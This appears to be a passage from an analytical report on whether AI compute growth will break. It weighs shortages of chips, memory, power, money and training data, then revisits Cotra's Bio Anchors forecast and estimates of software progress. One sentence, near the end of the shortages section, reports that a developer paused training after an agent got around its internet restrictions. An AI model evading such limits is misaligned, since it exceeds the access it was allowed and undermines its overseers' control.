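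Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch's evidence for this isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA's sales up to July 2026 included none of its new Rubin chips. In the third quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped by shipping about 65% more chips, each on average about 1.2 times as powerful. One quarter from one supplier isn't enough to show whether overall growth has slowed, but a forecaster should wait for the Rubin sales before announcing another break.

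### Five possible shortages

AI computing needs chips, memory, electricity and money at the same time, so its growth depends on the scarcest of them. Training also needs data. In the table, the date of 2028 for money comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong. The other figures come from Epoch AI, including a 2024 forecast about data by Villalobos and colleagues.

| Input | Present growth | Claimed limit | Time to the limit | Substitutes | Who says so |
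|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power sold: × 2.5 a year (October 2026) | Supply of advanced logic wafers, of which AI chips took about 11% in 2025 | Nearly four years, by the calculation below | Wafers now used for phones and PCs; faster chips | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Memory | Spending: × 2.7 in 2025 | Four chip designers already buy nearly the whole supply | Reached in 2025, expected to last through 2027 | New production lines; capacity now used for other memory | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
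| Power | Largest site: × 2.3 a year (September 2026) | Power connections and construction time | No agreed date | Several smaller sites; more computing per watt | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Money | Large cloud companies' capital spending: × 1.7 a year (May 2026) | AI investment is nearing 1% of world output | "Next few years" (Epoch AI); after 2028 (Nesov) | Debt; revenue; cheaper computing | Epoch AI, May 2026; Nesov, 2025 |
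| Training data | About × 2.2 a year, if text grows in step with model size (November 2026) | About 300 trillion tokens of public text | 2026 to 2032 | Repeated text; practice tasks | Villalobos and colleagues, 2024 |

### Chips and memory

An AI chip depends on three scarce inputs. Logic dies do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) hold the data and deliver it quickly, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC makes the logic dies and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

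Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component the four leading US designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) buy. In late 2024 and early 2025 they bought nearly all of TSMC's advanced packaging. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the component in shortest supply in 2025.

AI chip designers can grow faster than the factories by taking a larger share of the supply, as long as other customers still buy some of it. The other customers' share is a reserve, as spare cooling capacity was for processor makers, and the headroom formula shows how long it can last. If the designers want 2.5 times as much computing power each year, and each unit of a component supports 1.4 times as much computing as the year before, they need about 1.8 times as many units each year. The table assumes that factories add no capacity.

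| Component | Share bought by the four designers in 2025 | Growth possible by taking the rest | Time until it is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Nearly all, in the second half | None | Already used up |
| Advanced packaging | 80 to 85%, after TSMC expanded | × 1.2 | 3 to 5 months |
| Advanced logic | About 11% | × 9 | Nearly 4 years |

Growth in AI's memory supply now depends almost entirely on new production. Its supply of logic chips has far more room to grow, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment use most of them, and AI firms can outbid the companies that make those devices. That room will probably shrink sooner than the table suggests, because those companies won't give up all their wafers. Epoch expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Rubin moves to TSMC's 3 nanometre process.

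American designers got part of their extra memory in 2025 from a change in export rules, a gain they can't repeat. Chinese companies had been major buyers, and Samsung shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. New US controls then closed that market, just as American designers needed more memory.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 (Somala, 2026, *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*). Spending on memory grew from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, while spending on all other components only doubled, from about $10 billion to $20 billion. The shares are uncertain. If the cost estimates for memory are all too high and those for the other components all too low, memory's share could be as low as 42% in early 2024 and 54% in late 2025. If the errors run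 the other way, it could be as high as 62% and 73%.

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence that memory is scarce than its rising share of costs. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them. Memory's cost share would have risen even at a constant price, because NVIDIA's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

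CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that in June 2026 a coalition of US trade associations, representing industries including carmakers, medical device makers and retailers, asked the government to address memory shortages. AI companies can evidently still draw memory production away from other uses, though at a rising price.

The memory shortage limits how many chips designers can sell, but memory has kept improving, and each chip has been getting more of it. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read and write data, had grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than the 3.3-fold growth in computing power it had reported two months earlier.

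### Power

A data centre's computing capacity, like a processor's, can be split into power and computing per watt. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
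| Computing capacity of the largest site | 7 months | × 3.3 | 100% |
| Power of the largest site | 10 months | × 2.3 | 70% |
| Computing per watt (the ratio) | about 23 months | × 1.4 | 30% |

More than two thirds of the growth therefore came from using more electricity. The figures for OpenAI imply a similar gain in efficiency. Its data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. This is only a weak check, because Epoch calculated the computing capacity from the power and chip specifications.

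Construction plans suggest that this driver will grow more slowly. In Epoch's June 2026 list, the record for a single site would rise from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, at Meta's Hyperion site. That would be a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. The old trend would reach about 5 million by January 2028.

The plans probably understate what companies will build. The June list shows no site above 1.1 million before October 2027, but Epoch AI put the largest known site at 1.5 million in November 2026. Companies can enlarge a site after an outside observer records its plans, and some 2028 projects may not be public yet. The predicted slowdown is therefore a reason to keep watching the list, but it does not yet show that the trend is breaking.

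Data centres also take a long time to build, about 2.1 years for a gigawatt-scale site. If the power capacity of the largest data centre keeps growing 2.3 times a year, a company that wants its new site to be the largest when it opens has to start one with almost six times the capacity of today's largest. Epoch argued in September 2025 that lead times will lengthen and slow the growth of computing. The mechanism is plausible because a company would have to commit more money further ahead, when it knows less about demand.

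In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* called power "a key constraint", but Epoch argued in a newsletter the following month that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Both can be true if companies can get around the constraint by paying more. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, so even if everything else doubled in price, the total would rise by only 40%, which a company that expects large profits from AI could afford.

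Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. In October 2025 Epoch worked out how a 10-gigawatt run could use about a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. If companies spread runs this way, a limit on the power available at one site would slow the growth of the largest data centres but not of the largest training runs.

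### Why money may matter most

Across the industry, growth in new computing power roughly equals growth in spending times growth in price-performance. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in the large cloud companies' capital spending at about 70% a year. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval 36 to 66%). Multiplying the two (1.7 × 1.49) gives about 2.5, which matches the measured growth in chip sales. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and the cloud companies aren't the only buyers. Still, it suggests that spending accounted for somewhat more than half of the growth.

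In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Nesov argues that developers can't keep raising their spending at the current pace much beyond 2028 unless AI becomes an enormous commercial success. Once spending stops growing, computing can grow only through better price-performance, which he puts at about 1.4 times a year. Epoch's price-performance figures give the same rate from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, although its fitted trend is 1.49 times a year.

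The next table starts from annual AI investment of $1 trillion in 2027, as Epoch suggests, and assumes that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.49 each year.

| Growth in new computing power per year | Growth in spending needed | Spending in 2030 | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 4 | × 2.7 | $19 trillion | 5 years |
| × 2.5 | × 1.7 | $4.7 trillion | 7.5 years |
| × 1.49 | none | $1 trillion | 17 years |

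According to Epoch, $1 trillion is almost 1% of the world's annual output. Fourfold growth would require nearly a fifth of today's output by 2030, which is out of reach unless AI greatly enlarges the economy. Even the present 2.5-fold growth would require more than 4%, which would be extraordinary, though the table alone doesn't rule it out.

The leading developers could hide a slowdown for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports in November 2026 that spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the end of 2025, the two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity.

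Suppose the leading developers hold 20% of the world's computing capacity, and their capacity grows fourfold each year while the world's grows 2.5-fold. They would need the entire world supply after about 3.4 years, in 2029. In Epoch's illustration, which assumes threefold growth for the world, their share reaches about 80% within five years. In practice they would have to slow before either point, because other users would still need chips. Their growth could fall from about fourfold to 2.5-fold a year when they can no longer increase their share, and then to about 1.5-fold when total spending levels off.

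The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, mainly makes models more expensive to run, according to a February 2026 summary by Epoch AI. Developers pay for a larger training run once, but they pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Epoch replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. This reply weakens the claim that any particular ability stays expensive, but frontier developers keep moving on to new abilities.

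### Can the spending continue?

One reply to Nesov is that lenders will supply the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Investors have since lent nearly $50 billion for the project. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years, and $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites.

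Suppliers carry much of the risk. Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. The larger part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while investors demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion they lent without protection.

The study concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence supports this for 2026 and 2027 but is much less informative about the years after 2028. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the first deal's price, the chips alone would cost up to about $700 billion, and the guarantees would have to grow with the debt.

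The large cloud companies also have less cash to spare. In June 2026, Epoch estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep raising investment. Cash flow can grow, since it has no fixed physical limit, but a company that already spends all of it can no longer raise investment by spending a larger share.

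Revenue growth is a stronger argument against a shortage of money. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their combined revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending on computing, the companies can pay for the additional computing themselves.

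You and Bye explain why this might not last. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have caused a one-time jump, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Growth may already be slowing, since combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. The total also overstates the money available, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

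Revenue is now roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, it would equal today's world economy in a little over six years. So revenue growth must slow by the early 2030s unless AI transforms the economy, an exception Nesov allows for. The reply can move his date by several years but can't remove the limit.

The world's stock of AI computing power would keep growing even if spending leveled off. The stock tripled in 2025. If spending then stayed flat, price-performance improved by 49% a year and no chips were retired, the stock would double in the first year and grow by factors of about 1.7 and 1.6 in the next two. Growth in sales of new computing power would slow immediately, from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, so a forecaster would see the break in quarterly sales well before it was clear in the total stock.

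Software can also get more work out of the same chips. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6. The remaining factor of about 1.8 may help companies serve more customers and earn more revenue, but training doesn't necessarily become more efficient at the same rate.

### Training data

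Developers measure training text in *tokens* (words or pieces of words). In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 update estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032.

The headroom formula gives a date inside the newer range. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so if both grow at the same rate, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, which implies 2.2-fold annual growth in text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, one twentieth of the estimated stock of text. At this rate, developers would use the whole stock in about 3.7 years, or by early 2028.

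The date in the 2022 forecast has passed, and as of November 2026 Epoch AI still reports fivefold annual growth in training compute, although it has few data on the leading closed models after early 2025. The 2024 forecast can't be scored yet because its date range has only just begun. Scoring it will be hard if developers keep the size of their training sets secret.

Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030, commissioned by the AI developer Google DeepMind, examined the supply of data, computing and power. According to the *Epoch impact report 2025*, it concluded that every bottleneck it examined could probably be overcome, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

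Developers can reuse text, but doubling the usable stock would delay the shortage by only about ten months at the rate above. Reinforcement learning is a more promising substitute because, instead of more text, it needs tasks whose answers a computer can check. A market for such tasks already exists, and Epoch interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories about it in January 2026. However, a model has to generate many attempts at each task, which takes computing power, so replacing text this way eases the data shortage but worsens the shortages of chips and money.

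### Which shortage binds now?

Claims about the current bottleneck have changed within months. Epoch's component data suggest that packaging was the bottleneck until early 2025 and memory after that. In late 2025, much of the discussion was about power. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand, although the large cloud companies were expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. A month later, Epoch found that demand for tokens from AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

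Some of these claims are about different shortages. Packaging and memory limit how many chips manufacturers can make, power limits where companies can run them, and Axios describes a shortage of the finished service. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which shows that working chips were scarce. Either a lack of chips or a lack of powered buildings to put them in could have caused that scarcity.

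Forecasting a break also requires knowing how quickly companies can relieve the next shortage, as well as which component is scarce now. Since 2024, the scarcest component has changed from packaging to memory, but sales of computing power have kept growing about 2.5 times a year. Each time, suppliers expanded production of the scarce component or designers found more of it elsewhere. Memory is the most likely limit through 2027, because relieving that shortage depends on factories that suppliers are already trying to expand. Without a much larger economy, only better price-performance could make up for a shortage of money, and it is improving too slowly to keep up the present pace. A lasting break after 2028 is therefore more likely to come from limits on spending than from a shortage of any component.

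A trend can also break for reasons other than a shortage of chips, memory, power, money or data. In August 2026, OpenAI halted part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. Calculating the headroom for each resource would not have predicted either pause.

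## Has a break in one AI input slowed AI progress?

A slowdown in chips or spending matters mainly if AI systems then improve more slowly, and two cases partly test whether they do. In 2020 a forecaster split AI progress into drivers and put a number on each, so readers can now compare her numbers with what happened. In 2025 OpenAI released a flagship model that probably took less computing to train than its predecessor, yet AI abilities kept improving.

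### A forecast built from drivers

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast became known as Bio Anchors because she used biological comparisons to estimate how much computing such a model would need. The most extreme comparison was to all the computation in animal brains over evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. More modest ones started from a single human brain. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she gave the comparisons a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the chance that all were far too low.

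To estimate what a developer could afford, she multiplied three drivers:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × software efficiency

Each driver grows exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling. The forecasts in the table come from *Transformative AI and Compute*, which describes her model. The outcomes mostly follow Scott Alexander's review of February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

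| Driver | Forecast in 2020 | Growth per year in the forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years, then levels off after a millionfold gain | × 1.3 | Close to the forecast |
| Spending on one training run | Rises to at most 1% of the largest economy's output | – | Growth close to the forecast, level still far below the cap |
| Training time | Left out | none | Grew about 1.5-fold a year |
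| Software | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3 years, for a total gain of 10 to 100,000 times | × 1.26 to 1.41 | About × 3, with wide uncertainty |

Cotra also split the price of computing into parts. Over about 20 years, she expected a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chips designed for deep learning, and three factors of 2 from cheaper production, for a total of 144. If anything, this was cautious, since Epoch AI recently estimated that computing per dollar from AI chips grows 49% a year, compared with 32% in the forecast.

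### Which parameter misled the forecast?

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) reports that the model gave a probability of about 15% for transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. By early 2026, most forecasts that Alexander considered current ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He attributes most of the difference to the software parameter. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose later model built on hers, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Software progress was 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

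On a log scale, software accounts for about 77% of the shortfall (ln(3.0/1.3) / ln(10.7/3.6)). Most of the rest probably came from longer training runs, which the model doesn't include.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on software than on any other part of the model. Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, measured how much computing it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. That amount had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal nobody has reached.

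That cautious adjustment explains less than a third of her error. Most of the error came from her source, because a halving every 16 months is growth of only 1.68-fold a year, well short of threefold. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while work at the frontier still had many.

Some critics of the review reply that the real error was in the estimated requirement. They object that averaging very different biological comparisons can produce a reasonable-looking number even if none of them is relevant to AI. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

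The update Alexander relies on gives the critics more support than his review suggests. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) put newer figures into Davidson's model, which originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox reports the effect of each change separately.

| Change to Davidson's model | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
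| Faster growth in compute and software | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander attributes a revised date of 2030 to the new growth rates, but those rates alone would move the date only to late 2034. The larger shift came from Crox cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ effective operations to 2 × 10³². He cut it because he guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a guess he admits is hard to support with data.

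The date alone can't show which parameter was wrong. Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the requirement at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. A forecaster who kept the slower rate could also reach the earlier date by lowering the requirement about 300,000-fold. The growth rates can already be measured, but nobody will know the requirement until someone builds such a system. The median of 2050 hasn't yet been proved wrong, though it may look far too late.

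Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten questioned whether any single parameter was to blame, and suggested that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used a higher figure for software progress, she might have changed other parameters to keep a respectable date, without meaning to deceive anyone. Alexander thought this unlikely, because there was only one suitable study of software progress, which left her little room to choose. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of them simply a higher software rate, so the model had room for other answers.

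Neither side can prove its case from the published figures. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall opinion, but the model could have shaped her opinion or been shaped by it. Splitting a forecast into drivers gives forecasters more parameters to adjust, but it also lets later readers find which one was wrong. If Cotra had published only a date, nobody could have traced the error to software.

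### When one developer's training runs stopped growing

OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its models, so all the figures here are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 (March 2023), more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 therefore used about 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4. If training compute had grown at its usual rate of four- to fivefold a year, GPT-5 would have used 30 to 50 times as much as GPT-4.

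Improvement in the best models' abilities didn't slow down with it. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, faster than before.

However, the break was in one company's series and not necessarily in the aggregate trend. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released a month before GPT-5, used about five times as much training compute for similar performance. The case shows that a developer could keep up with the frontier without a larger training run, but not what would happen if every developer's runs stopped growing.

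Two other uses of computing made up the difference. In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers had begun to add much more reinforcement learning after pre-training, in which the model practices tasks. They also let models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI (2026) says these reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, sustained the acceleration in scores on the leading tests.

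Ho and Berg estimate that switching to reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. With pre-training compute growing 4.2-fold a year, developers would need about 1.6 years to get the same gain from larger runs.

Reasoning models may not explain the whole acceleration. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the index began to rise faster. Either something else contributed, such as better training data, or the fitted date of the break is a few months early. A one-time gain of this size can also raise the measured slope for a year or two without changing the long-run rate.

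### How far does the parallel with clock speed go?

After chip makers stopped raising clock speeds, they still got more transistors each year and used them to add cores. Similarly, OpenAI had more chips each year while the training compute of its flagship model levelled off, so it could use more of them for experiments, reinforcement learning and longer answers. The benefits became uneven in both cases. Extra cores helped programs that could split their work, and reinforcement learning helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

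The reasons for the change differ, though. Chip makers gave up higher clock speeds because of heat, which affected all of them. No comparable limit stopped OpenAI from training a larger model, as Grok 4 and its own GPT-4.5 show. Reinforcement learning was a better use of additional chips because developers had so far used little compute for it. OpenAI could return to larger training runs when that advantage fades, while processor designers couldn't return to the old growth in clock speed.

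The outcome is also harder to compare because AI capability has no agreed unit. Engineers could measure a processor by the seconds it took to finish a program, but a point on a capability index has no such concrete meaning. Whether a trend bends depends on the scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every few months, its logarithm rises in a straight line, while the length itself rises ever more steeply. If the graph instead shows the share of a fixed set of tasks that AI can do, the curve flattens as the share nears 100%.

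Alexander notes that METR's series also speeds up around 2024, so the acceleration doesn't depend only on how Epoch built its index. But the two measures cover many of the same models and may both be biased towards tasks that are easy to score.

The new drivers also have limits. In early 2025, reinforcement learning probably used only 1 to 10% as much computing as pre-training, and OpenAI had increased it about tenfold from o1 to o3. One or two more tenfold increases would make it as large as pre-training, after which it can't grow faster than total training compute for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they couldn't sustain that pace of growth. Cost limits how long answers can get, since at some length it becomes cheaper to pay a person.

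Reinforcement learning may also depend on pre-training, the driver it replaced. A model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than larger, longer-trained ones. If this holds at the frontier, developers could leave pre-training alone for a few years and then find that reinforcement learning no longer helps much until they train a larger model.

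### Why software progress is hard to track

Forecasters can count chips and estimate their speed, but they can't observe software progress directly. Instead, they compare models of similar ability and estimate how much less training compute the later one needed. They credit software with any progress that compute doesn't explain, much as the Stanford processor study credited design with any progress that manufacturing didn't explain.

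Epoch AI's newsletter collects four estimates for language models, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a second study by Ho and colleagues (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), and Scher (2025).

| Study | Compute needed for the same ability falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
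| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6, 10 or 20, depending on the method | 2 to 50, 2 to 400 or 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 (overall guess 20) | 2 to 200 for the overall guess |

The newsletter's own best guess is a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over three years, a 3-fold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold, and a 20-fold yearly gain compounds to 8,000-fold. No other driver of AI progress has such a wide range.

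One method estimates how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of ability is falling by fitting a line through the compute of successive models that reach it. With few models, the estimate can be absurd. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. But the two models came from companies with different methods that released similar models a few weeks apart, so the difference in compute doesn't measure a month of progress.

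The other method fits a statistical model to many systems. Some versions assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which biases the estimate if the developers with the best software also train the largest models. Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be up to nine times lower than one of these studies found.

Errors in estimating compute also distort estimates of software progress. Suppose a developer trains with lower-precision numbers without disclosing it, and outsiders underestimate its compute by half. Over one year, the measured rate of software progress would be twice the true rate. Over five years, the same error would inflate the annual rate by only 15%, so comparisons over longer periods are more reliable.

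*Distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT needed a trained teacher, and training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute. Counting only DistilBERT's 3% gives a misleading 33-fold software gain.

Better data may account for a good part of the remainder. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that the usual term "algorithmic progress" is misleading for this reason. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models and data between 2019 and 2025. The model design changed from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and the data changed from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit to a far larger collection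 that a trained program had filtered for usefulness. Data contributed more, although they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered little.

### Software gains that grow with compute

If progress were tenfold a year, the gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be a millionfold. That is hard to believe, according to the newsletter, because the two designs don't look that different. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They find that a few inventions save more computing as models get larger, so progress that seems to come from a steady stream of new ideas may come mostly from the growing benefit of old ones.

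The team trained small models of two designs. The older LSTM reads text one token at a time, while the Transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many tokens at once. Prediction error (the *loss*) fell with training compute C according to

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with C to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything new.

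The second invention was a better way to divide compute between model size and data. Under a rule published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute made the model 5.4 times as large and used 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that, for the same increase in compute, both should grow about threefold. The error in the 2020 rule had little effect at the small scales of the earlier experiments.

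Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the compute of 2023 and added published or measured estimates for other changes.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | × 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | × 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | × 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | × 3,360 | 100% |

The first two rows, 88% of the total, depend on scale. For small models, all the tested changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. This is less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains, because some improvements overlap.

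Other evidence points to slower progress at small scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with a recent program that matches it for $73. If cheaper hardware accounts for a sixfold drop in cost, software accounts for the remaining drop of about 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than twofold a year. The sixfold figure is rough, and the software gain includes better use of the chips as well as savings in compute.

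If most software gains depend on scale, a forecaster can't predict software and compute separately. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and software threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. Now suppose spending stops rising and compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year. The table assumes that the scale-dependent share of software progress slows by the same proportion as growth in the logarithm of compute.

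| Share of software progress that depends on scale | Software progress after the slowdown | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 3.0 | × 4.5 |
| Half | × 2.0 | × 3.0 |
| 88% | × 1.5 | × 2.2 |

A forecaster who treats software as independent of compute would expect growth about twice as fast as in the last row. The two have positive covariance, because a shortfall in compute would also cause a shortfall in software. Slower compute growth could also delay new inventions, because researchers may overlook an idea that helps only large models until someone can run a large test.

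The 88% depends on the starting point. The team considers a series of ever larger Transformers that use *mixture-of-experts*, a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who applies the 63% rate to today's models would expect improvements that developers are already using.

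The extrapolation is also long, from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ operations to a 2023 scale more than 10,000 times larger. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent inventions still accounted for most of the gain. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, though, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than Transformers.

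Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only a sevenfold gain, about 20% of software progress on a log scale. They warned that this estimate could be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute. So the two studies disagree mainly about whether to count the Transformer's growing advantage as part of the original invention.

Other findings could raise or lower the scale-dependent share. Gundlach's team treated mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. It also cites a study in which filtering the training data helps small models but eventually hurts large ones.

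Scale can't explain all of the progress in 2025 because, as Epoch AI points out, capabilities improved that year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than old inventions working better at larger scale. Gundlach's study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the recent progress would continue if compute growth slowed. To find out, developers could apply the same reinforcement learning to models of very different sizes and measure how the gain changes on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has published such an experiment.
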